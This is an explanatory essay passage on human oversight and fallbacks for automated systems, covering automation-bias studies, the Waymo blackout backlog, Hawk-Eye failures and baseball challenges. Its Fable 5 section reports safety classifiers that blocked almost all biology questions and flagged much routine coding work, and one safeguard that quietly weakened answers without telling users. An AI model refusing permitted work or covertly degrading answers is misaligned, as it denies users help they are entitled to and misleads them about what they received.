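Across all seven requirements, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0%, and students who used it worked 25.9% faster. They corrected most of the assistant's errors but accepted some that students working alone avoided. The assistant saved the most time when students had to search many pages for a fact, because checking a quoted passage is much quicker than finding it.

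In the court study, the assistant was more accurate than students working alone on every requirement, yet students using it slightly outperformed it on six of the seven. The differences could be due to chance, but at least the students did not make the assistant's results much worse. This is a better result than older research would suggest. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

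The court might get different results. Its attorneys have more experience than the students but less time, and the experiment gave both groups a checklist that the court doesn't normally use.

### When the machine's answer influences the reviewer

A reviewer who has seen the machine's answer may stop judging the case independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having reason or means to reject it. Anchoring is a related effect in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have seen.

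Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested both with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The AI was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

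The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But even a small change in an estimate can matter if it crosses a cut-off. One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that cut-off. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert's estimate moved across the cut-off to the AI's side. These changes corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.

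Those 38 cases give the study an automation bias rate of 7% of all assessments. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so experts must have deferred to it in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Some of the 38 might have changed anyway, because people's estimates vary from day to day, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Leaving out a constant term, it is

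$$\text{final} = 0.55 \times \text{own} + 0.44 \times \text{AI}$$

An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one. There were 19 harmful crossings of the threshold both with and without the limit, but estimates made under the limit were further from the truth.

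Giving the AI nearly half the weight is reasonable if it is about as accurate as the expert and makes different mistakes. But the experts also moved towards its poor estimates, though not as far. More experienced experts relied on it less.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age from nine countries who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

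In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The advice was right in about half of all trials in these rounds. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment did not test this. AI was also more familiar in 2025, when the cadets answered, than in 2022, when the public did. In practice rounds, the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing between two options, while the cadets scored 77%. People who are guessing have little reason to reject advice, so some of the public's errors may reflect lack of skill more than bias. However, the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

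Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. That figure is probably misleading, because the study seems to have included trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions gave AI advice, which makes about 1,560 easy trials with advice, close to the 1,592 that the study analysed.

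### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers are often looking for something rare. The Banner reported that fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's thousands of Omnilert alerts required a call to the police. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

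People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they say "yes", because "no" has nearly always been right. That reluctance makes sense if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but not if a miss is much worse, as when someone overlooks a gun or a cancer.

Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms with known diagnoses, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's routine work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a separate session, where half of all the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

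In the court study, only six of the 204 reviews in each group involved a case without adequate proof of who owned the debt. Students caught this defect in three of the six reviews done with the assistant and three of the six done without it. Six reviews per group are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that an assistant that helps with ordinary cases may not help with rare ones.

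Reviewing gun alerts differs from searching a whole picture because the software has already marked the suspicious object. Reviewers should therefore be less likely to stop searching too soon, but they may still come to expect every alert to be false.

Suppose five of 1,000 alerts show real guns, and a reviewer confirms 95% of those and 2% of the rest. The reviewer will confirm about five real guns and 20 harmless objects, so about four out of five confirmed alerts will be false. Police officers who respond to a confirmed alert will therefore probably find no gun. Overall accuracy would not reveal a careless reviewer, because someone who cancelled every alert without looking would be right 99.5% of the time.

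A good classifier can reduce the rare-target problem by sending reviewers cases where targets are more common. In the MASAI trial, for example, only the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists. The cases the classifier clears then contain even fewer targets, so anyone who spot-checks them will find it harder to stay alert.

### Making review more reliable

One remedy is to hide the machine's prediction from reviewers. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this with wildlife camera photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). Reviewers were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred a photograph but not what it had predicted. This makes sense because a system defers the cases where its predictions are least reliable, so showing a prediction biases reviewers towards it while giving them little information.

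Reviewers can also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. The machine can still influence them afterwards. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment answered first, and some still switched to a wrong answer. But comparing the two answers shows where the person and the machine disagree, and those cases can go to someone else. Answering first does take more time. In the court study, much of the benefit came from seeing where the evidence was, so a court that wanted independent judgements could show the relevant passages first and the recommendation afterwards.

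Adding known test cases lets operators measure how many real targets reviewers miss. Airports, for example, insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the gun-alert reviewers received 50 test images of guns along with the 1,000 alerts, the share of guns would rise from 0.5% to about 5%, which might also make reviewers more alert. A reviewer who confirmed 45 of the 50 would probably have a true detection rate between 78% and 97%. The five real guns alone would be too few for a useful estimate. The test images have to be realistic, and the system has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them. They would have been dangerous in Baltimore County, where a cancelled alert still led to an armed response.

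Narrower questions helped the law students. The question in Austin was also narrow, but the students' questions each had a single subject, and the students could check each recommendation against a quoted passage. Waymo could have asked separately whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether any stop arm was out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. It could also have required the agent to confirm that the stop arms were folded in and the red lights were off before the car moved, so that a hurried or careless "No" would have kept the car stopped.

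A second reviewer can greatly reduce false alarms. If two reviewers, each as good as the one in the gun example, must both confirm an alert, false confirmations fall from about 20 to 0.4 per 1,000 alerts, while missed guns rise from 0.25 to about 0.5. If either reviewer can confirm an alert, missed guns fall to about 0.01 and false confirmations rise to about 39. The better rule depends on which error is worse. These figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both see the same blurred picture or the second knows what the first decided.

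### What the law expects of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design the systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or override its output, and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must normally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it.

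Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

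Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Reviewers who are told about automation bias, for instance, may still be unable to resist it. Green also warned that requiring oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable and let the agencies and companies responsible for it avoid blame.

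The newer experiments partly support this criticism. Experienced pathologists followed some bad advice, but the law students caught most of the assistant's errors when they could check its sources. Green proposed that, before adopting an algorithm, government agencies should have to show that their planned oversight works. Baltimore County would have struggled to meet that standard. Investigators heard that school administrators had received training on Omnilert before it went live, but could not verify this because there were no attendance logs.

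## Fallback when no answer can be trusted in time

Human review helps only if the reviewer answers before the system has to act. A court can leave a file on a desk overnight, but a driverless car has to do something while it waits at a junction. To work well, this fallback has to meet four requirements:

- It starts reliably when it is needed.
- It leaves the system in a safer state than carrying on would.
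- It does not depend on whatever has just failed.
- It includes a way back to normal operation.

Suppose mud covers the camera of a delivery robot on a pavement. The robot first has to detect that it can't see, and its classifier's confidence may not reveal this. Stopping at the edge of the pavement is safer than driving blind, but stopping halfway across a road may not be. The robot needs another sensor to find the edge, because a fallback that relies on the muddy camera fails along with it. Somebody then has to clean the lens, and the robot has to check the picture before it sets off again.

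The condition for returning to normal operation should usually be stricter than the condition for leaving it. If the robot stopped whenever the picture's sharpness fell below 0.5 and restarted as soon as it rose above 0.5, a loose leaf on the lens could make it stop and start every few seconds. Requiring a sharpness of at least 0.7 for a minute before restarting would prevent that.

### Five kinds of fallback

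| Fallback | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | A delivery robot halts | It may stop somewhere dangerous or block others |
| Continue with reduced function | A car slows down in fog | What still works may depend on the part that failed |
| Use a simpler rule | A car treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop | The rule ignores details that may matter |
| Hand over to another model | A chatbot passes a request to a weaker model | The second model may be less useful or make the same mistake |
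| Undo and repeat | A tennis umpire orders a replay | The second attempt may turn out differently |

The right choice depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do and whether the system can reverse its actions. The shop from earlier sections can leave a strange message unsorted until the morning, so stopping does little harm. Undoing works only if the system has done nothing permanent. The AI agent that cancelled a flight before looking for a new seat had no booking to go back to.

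A system can also use several fallbacks in order. A car in fog might slow down first, then leave the motorway, and stop only if its sensors get worse. Each step reduces the service further, so designers want the system to go no further than the problem requires.

### When stopping is safe enough

Engineers call the safe state of a driverless car its minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A level 3 system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits, but a level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The standard allows anything from stopping in the current lane to driving back to a depot.

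In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that this definition needs a minimum level of safety for the stopped car. Without one, a car that halts in a busy lane may count as having reached its minimal risk condition. Smith proposes that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane in a way a human driver would not. The term "minimal risk condition" may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which Smith regrets.

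Leaving the lane is not always safer, as a crash in San Francisco showed on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed the next month, its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* recounts that regulators took away Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

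The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often a sensible fallback after a minor collision. The software chose between stopping and pulling over based on its mistaken assessment of the crash, so the fallback depended on the part of the system that had just failed. Cruise changed the software to keep cars still after a crash like this one. A stricter rule would forbid a car to move after any collision until a person had checked its camera images, but every car that crashed would then depend on someone answering promptly.

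### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests for confirmation spiked and the agents fell behind. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

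The city's figures come from a supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews on their way to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

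City officials also struggled to reach the company. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reconstructs the evening from text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 4 p.m. Waymo was still telling reporters that its cars were serving the city. At 5:46 the mayor wrote that one of them was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6, telling cars to pull over and returning them to their depots in waves. All the places the mayor had reported had been clear since before 7, but nobody told him until Mawakana wrote at 8:24.

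Waymo's figures and the city's measure different things, so they don't show what share of crossings went wrong. One car can cross many signals, and Waymo has not said how many of the 7,000 crossings needed an agent's answer. The city's total of 1,500 is also hard to reconcile with *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs), which puts the whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. The city may have counted some cars more than once, or the fleet may have been larger than reported.

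Accounts of the cause differ too. Waymo blamed the surge in requests, both in December and at the hearing. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Smith, writing soon after the blackout, thought either was possible. The agents might also have answered, Smith added, but suggested nothing that the cars' software would accept as safe. The cause matters because more agents would shorten a backlog but would not help cars that had lost their connection.

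Whichever explanation is right, the confirmation checks undermined a reasonable fallback. The four-way stop is a simple rule that a car can follow without outside help. Asking an agent to confirm it made the car depend on a small number of people, who were also getting requests from cars at all the other junctions darkened by the blackout. Waiting in the junction was also unsafe, at least for the ambulance held up behind the car.

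Waymo said at the hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News. Insurance Journal reported that the fleet had more than 2,500 cars in December, or at least about 36 cars per agent. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors the exact ratio, how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

Experts disagree about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would be safer. He said the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but regulators had insisted on one. Waymo's 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but that support is limited because the company did not say how many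 its cars made unaided.

Waymo has moved closer to Riggs's position. It now sends its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By March it had also given its emergency hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

The new information about power cuts addresses one kind of emergency, and the next ones were different. In July 2026, holiday traffic in San Francisco kept some Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waiting had seemed safe, but it used up the charge the cars needed to get out of the way. In November, Waymo paused the service again after several robotaxis could not navigate flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses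 service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### When edge cases arrive together

An invented example shows how a backlog like this can grow. A company has 1,000 cars, and its agents can answer 20 requests a minute. A car that requests help waits for the answer before it drives on. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 100 minutes between requests, so the fleet makes about 10 requests a minute and the agents are busy only half the time.

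Then the traffic lights fail, and each car can drive for only 5 minutes before it has to ask an agent for help. If all 1,000 cars were driving, they would make 200 requests a minute, ten times as many as the agents can answer. Cars join the queue faster than they leave it until only 100 are still driving and requests have fallen to the 20 a minute that the agents can handle. At that rate, each of the other 900 cars waits 45 minutes for an answer.

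In general, if $N$ cars share agents who can answer $\mu$ requests a minute, and each car drives for $T$ minutes between requests, the average wait in an overloaded system is

$$W = \frac{N}{\mu} - T$$

Here, that is 1,000/20 − 5 = 45 minutes. The queue begins to build once $T$ falls below 50 minutes.

| Minutes driven between requests | Requests a minute if every car is driving | Cars waiting | Wait |
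| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | Few | Short |
| 25 | 40 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 200 | 900 | 45 minutes |

The queue also grows quickly. If the cars meet dark junctions at random times, about 570 will be waiting after 5 minutes and about 780 after 10. A manager who noticed the problem after 15 minutes would find most of the fleet already stopped.

Doubling the number of agents would still leave 800 cars waiting for 20 minutes each. Making requests rarer would be more effective. If the cars could handle nine out of ten dark junctions without asking, each would drive for 50 minutes between requests and the agents could just keep up. Waymo's software change takes this approach. A time limit would also help, because a car that had waited two minutes could pull over at the nearest safe place, clearing the junction even if the answer was still 43 minutes away.

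When the blackout ends and the traffic lights come back on, the agents would still have 900 requests to answer, and the cars they had released would be sending new ones. Clearing the queue would take just over an hour. Most of the old requests would no longer matter by then because the lights would be working, so the company could cancel them all and have each car reassess its junction. Smith suspects that companies across the industry manage such queues poorly. Smith also notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might free a car that was still blocked by another.

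On ordinary days, 20 answers a minute is ample. If the fleet averages 10 requests a minute and each car needs help independently of the others, more than 20 requests will arrive in fewer than two minutes out of every thousand. But edge cases often have a common cause, and then they arrive together. A blackout confuses every car at once, and a courier strike could send the shop hundreds of unfamiliar complaints in one morning. The system needs either enough reviewers for such a day or a fallback that works without them.

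Testing one car at a time can't reveal this problem. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency planning that allows for lost communications and overwhelmed agents. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo over the school buses, told Reuters that companies should need extra permits once their fleets pass a certain size, and that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

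### A system that was switched off

At Wimbledon on 6 July 2025, two days before the Fritz–Khachanov point, nobody told the umpire that the line-calling system was off, whereas the people at the blackout could see that something was wrong.

Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was serving to Sonay Kartal on Centre Court at 4–4 in the first set, one point from winning the game. Kartal's shot landed well past the baseline, but Hawk-Eye made no call. Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and an automated voice called "stop". The umpire, Nico Helwerth, telephoned for advice and ordered the point replayed because the system had not tracked the ball (Sridhar, 2025, *Tennis-Wimbledon reaffirms faith in technology as umpire in line-calling storm rests*). Kartal won the replayed point and the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

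Staff normally switch off the ball tracking between matches, but somebody had done it by mistake during play. Fendrich reports that tracking was off for three points, while BBC Sport's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025) puts it at one game. The club's chief executive said the review official and the Hawk-Eye official should both have told the umpire, but neither did. Wimbledon had 50 operators watching 144 screens in its line-calling hub at the time.

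The missing trigger was especially serious because silence counts as "in", so a system that is off looks the same as one that has judged every ball in. The same thing had happened in Rome two months earlier. Oddo (2025) describes a match in which Peyton Stearns thought she had saved a break point because the system did not call her return out. The umpire learned only after her opponent appealed that the system had not been working during the point.

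Engineers often solve this problem with a "heartbeat", a signal that a working system sends at regular intervals. If Hawk-Eye sent one every second, a light on the umpire's chair could turn red whenever two in a row failed to arrive. The alarm would need its own power supply, but no official would have to remember to tell the umpire about the failure.

The club instead removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, and said the error could not happen again. This fixed one cause of silent failure, but there was still no alarm. The next day, the system missed the start of Fritz's point, and again the umpire found out only when something obviously wrong happened during the rally.

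### What the rules prescribe

Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026) makes the review official responsible for monitoring the system. It also applies the International Tennis Federation's procedures unless the Grand Slams specify otherwise. Combined with ITF's *Duties and Procedures for Officials* (2025), it gives these steps for a failure of live line calling:

1. The review official immediately tells the chair umpire and the tournament referee.
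2. The match stops.
3. The review official keeps them informed by radio about how long the repair will take.
4. The referee or supervisor decides how, when and where the match will resume.
5. If the repair would take too long, they can suspend or postpone the match, move it to another court, bring in line umpires if any are available, or have the chair umpire call every line.
6. Once the system works again and has passed a test, the review official tells the umpire and the referee.

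This fallback is well designed in most respects. Line umpires and the chair umpire don't need the cameras, so they can take over no matter what has gone wrong with the system, and play returns to normal only after a test. But every later step depends on the first, which failed on Centre Court.

The steps also cover a system that has stopped working, but not the point in play when it stopped. According to Open Court, the umpire on the men's tour may call the ball if the system doesn't. If the umpire isn't completely sure, the players replay the point. This applies only if the shot ended the point or a player stopped to query it.

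The main objection to replays, as Pavlyuchenkova's match shows, is that they can take a point away from the player who won it. Suppose a server wins 60% of her points and has a game point that would go back to deuce if she lost it. A correct call of "out" would give her the game. A replay gives her a 60% chance of winning the game at once and, if she loses the point, a 69% chance of winning it from deuce, for a total of about 88%.

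A replay is never fairer on average than the umpire's best guess. If the umpire is 80% sure that the ball was out, giving the point to the server will be wrong 20% of the time. A replay works like a lottery that gives the server the point 60% of the time, whatever really happened. It will give the point to the wrong player in 44% of such cases:

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$$

The two methods are equally good only when the umpire has no idea where the ball landed.

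Replaying a point has the advantage of looking impartial. An umpire who guesses in favour of one player invites accusations of bias, especially on an important point. Pavlyuchenkova still alleged bias here, because she thought the replay showed favour to an opponent playing at home. She also said Helwerth told her afterwards that he had thought the ball was out. The club insisted that he had followed the correct process. Its chief executive said Helwerth could have made the call himself, but assumed he had not seen the ball well enough.

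When officials discover a mistake late, the ITF's procedures require a replay only in some cases. If they confirm during a rally that a second serve was out, the server loses the point. If a first serve was out and the call was delayed, the players replay the point.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate classifiers that checked each request for signs of cyberattacks, dangerous biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

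Here the classifier is unsure about the request rather than the answer. Someone looking for flaws in a program may want to repair it or attack it, and the classifier often can't tell which. Passing the request to a weaker model limits the harm if the person is an attacker. The cheap judge JEV, described earlier, instead passed its uncertain cases to a stronger model to get more of them right.

A mild fallback also makes it reasonable to flag requests on weaker evidence. Suppose that helping an attacker does 10,000 units of harm, refusing a harmless request does 10, and answering a harmless request with the weaker model does 2. A system that can only answer or refuse should refuse when the chance of misuse is above about 0.1%. If it can switch to the weaker model, and switching prevents all the harm from misuse, it should switch when the chance is above about 0.02%, and it never needs to refuse.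 More harmless requests would then trigger the fallback, but each mistake would harm the user less.

Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", much larger than in any earlier release. At first the system blocked almost all biology questions because Anthropic judged that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A new cybersecurity classifier, added at the end of June, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

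Later changes reduced the false alarms. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow, and switches caused by biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. With the next version, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the new version to look for software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them.

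These figures show how much false alarms fell, but not what share of the flagged requests were harmless. At launch, the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting both correct and mistaken switches. The share of mistaken switches could still be very high. If 10 of 10,000 sessions involved real misuse, and the classifiers caught all 10 but switched 500 sessions in total, 490 of the 500 switches, or 98%, would have been mistakes.

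According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation that has been switched to the weaker model stays there until the user switches it back. The classifiers may then flag the conversation again because the original request is still in it, so the user may have to edit that request before switching back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never wrote can cause a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

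The fallback made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not test it fully because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A score on such a test partly measures Opus 4.8 and the classifiers.

One safeguard in the original release of Fable 5 weakened answers without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says the system would do this for requests related to developing competing AI models, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company's help page now lists a narrow set of such requests among those that should cause a visible switch. The notice matters because users who know that a weaker model has answered can check the answer or ask elsewhere.

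## Finding confident errors through challenges and audits

In the threshold example, reviewers saw only cases with a confidence below 0.95, so they would not have seen any of the 20 unfamiliar inputs that the classifier got wrong with a confidence of 0.99. Finding errors like these requires a trigger for review that does not depend on the classifier's confidence. A review can start when somebody affected by a decision challenges it, when an auditor selects it at random, or when a second system gives a different answer.

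| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge | Errors that somebody notices and wants to reverse | Errors that nobody notices or that suit the person affected | Reviewing challenges to correct decisions |
| Random audit | Any common kind of error | Most individual errors, and nearly all rare kinds | Reviewing many correct decisions |
| Disagreement | Errors that the second system does not make | Errors that both systems make | Running the second system and reviewing its false alarms |

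Challenges work well in tennis because a wrong call nearly always harms one of two players who are watching the ball. They work less well in other uses. Scientists will object if their own peer reviews are wrongly labelled as AI-generated, but not if their AI-generated reviews pass as human. The default judgments in Los Angeles concerned people who had not responded to a lawsuit, so few of them were likely to challenge a mistake in the file.

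### The forehand on Court 5

In the first round of the 2026 US Open, Anna Kalinskaya led Anna Blinkova by a set and was serving at 2–2, 40–15 in the second. Kalinskaya hit a crosscourt forehand that television pictures showed landing well inside the sideline, but the electronic system called it out. According to EssentiallySports, she protested immediately, but the umpire said the ball was too close to overrule the call and refused her request for a supervisor. Just Women's Sports (2026) reports that officials tried to show a replay, but the screen showed a different point. Kalinskaya lost the game but won the match.

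The US Tennis Association (USTA) later said that a malfunction had caused the wrong call and that video review "should have been applicable", and acknowledged that officials had not followed the protocol. Kalinskaya had noticed the error and objected at once, which is all a challenge requires of the person affected, but the officials never started the review.

Two years earlier, Kalinskaya did get a review at the US Open, and the umpire still reached the wrong decision. In a third-round match, her opponent, Beatriz Haddad Maia, ran forward and just reached a drop shot. Kalinskaya asked for a video review of whether the ball had hit the ground on Haddad Maia's side after leaving her racket and before crossing the net. The review took four minutes, according to ABC News' *A wrong replay at the US Open*. The umpire, Miriam Bley, watched an angle that showed the ball had not bounced twice before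 Haddad Maia hit it, but not what happened next, and she let the point stand.

The television broadcast had another angle, which the video review official had not passed on. The USTA admitted the mistake the next day and reminded its staff to send umpires every applicable angle. This still relies on staff to recognise which angles matter. Giving the umpire direct access to the broadcast would be safer, since in both matches television viewers had better evidence than the person making the decision.

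### Should the machine's call be final?

The video reviews that Wimbledon introduced in 2026 don't cover electronic line calls, so a player in Kalinskaya's position would have no right to a review. Reuters reported that players on six show courts can request unlimited reviews of the umpire's own judgements.

The men's tour had already found one problem with its rules for electronic calls. In August 2024, Frances Tiafoe was serving at 4–5, 30–30 in Montreal when his opponent hit a return well long and the system made no call. The umpire learned by radio that the ball had been out but ordered a replay. Tiafoe double-faulted and eventually lost the set. Something similar happened to Taylor Fritz in Cincinnati a few days later. Open Court (2024) explains that both umpires followed the rules, which required a replay because neither missed ball had ended the point.

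The tour then changed the rule so that if the review official finds during a rally that an earlier ball was out, that decision stands, even if it comes late. The change corrects only missed "out" calls, because a wrong "out" call like the one against Kalinskaya stops the rally, and nobody can know how it would have ended.

Supporters of making electronic line calls final can point to speed and accuracy. Players can keep playing until they hear "out", without judging the ball themselves and risking stopping the point. The measurement error is small: *No ELC at Roland Garros?* (2026), a column on the one Grand Slam tournament that still uses line umpires, puts it at nearly 3 millimetres. A review may have no better evidence than the system's own measurement. In the tournament's 2024 final, the umpire overruled an "out" call on a serve by Carlos Alcaraz, and a television replay then showed the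 ball out by less than the system's margin of error.

The column argues that umpires should again have the power to overrule electronic calls on clay, where the ball leaves a mark and the systems may be less accurate. It gives two examples from Madrid in 2026. Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark outside the line after the system had given her opponent an ace, but the umpire said she wasn't allowed to overrule it. Alexander Zverev stopped playing when a forehand landed beyond the baseline without a call, and his appeal failed too, though he still supports electronic calling. But marks are irregular, and an umpire can pick the wrong one.

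The 3-millimetre figure applies to a system working normally. A malfunctioning system can be wrong by any distance, as Kalinskaya's match showed. The testing rules allow even a top-rated live system one missed or wrong call every 12 hours, so a tournament with 250 two-hour matches could have about 40 such errors and stay within the limit. Organisers could keep close calls final and allow a review only when video appears to show the ball at least 5 centimetres on the other side of the line. Players would then have no reason to dispute tiny measurement errors but could still get large ones corrected.

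### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball uses a camera system to correct human umpires. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the ball crossed the strike zone and a ball if it missed. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge the call immediately, and the camera system's decision is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the system confirms the umpire's call.

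Players made 10,557 challenges in the first season, or 4.35 per game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. The machine overturned 54% of the challenged calls. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* explains that catchers have the best view, from directly behind the plate, while pitchers are more than 50 feet away and often still moving when the ball arrives.

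A player can have a high success rate and still challenge poorly. The catcher J.T. Realmuto won 81% of his challenges, but Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, reports that he challenged only 27% of the calls he could have overturned. By the site's measure, his challenges were worth less than any other catcher's. The batter Bryce Harper won only 45% of his challenges, but he overturned 66% of the wrong calls against him, the highest share among regular challengers.

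The right level of confidence depends on how much the call matters. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a rule of thumb. If $G$ is the number of runs a team can expect to gain by reversing the call, and losing a challenge costs about 0.2 runs, a player should challenge when the chance of success, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{0.2}{0.2 + G}$$

*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) describes two calls that show the difference. Starling Marte took a third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Reversing it would have loaded the bases, a gain of 0.782 runs, so by this rule he needed to be only 20% sure. He didn't challenge, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with the bases empty, but the gain was only 0.032 runs, so he needed to be 86% sure.

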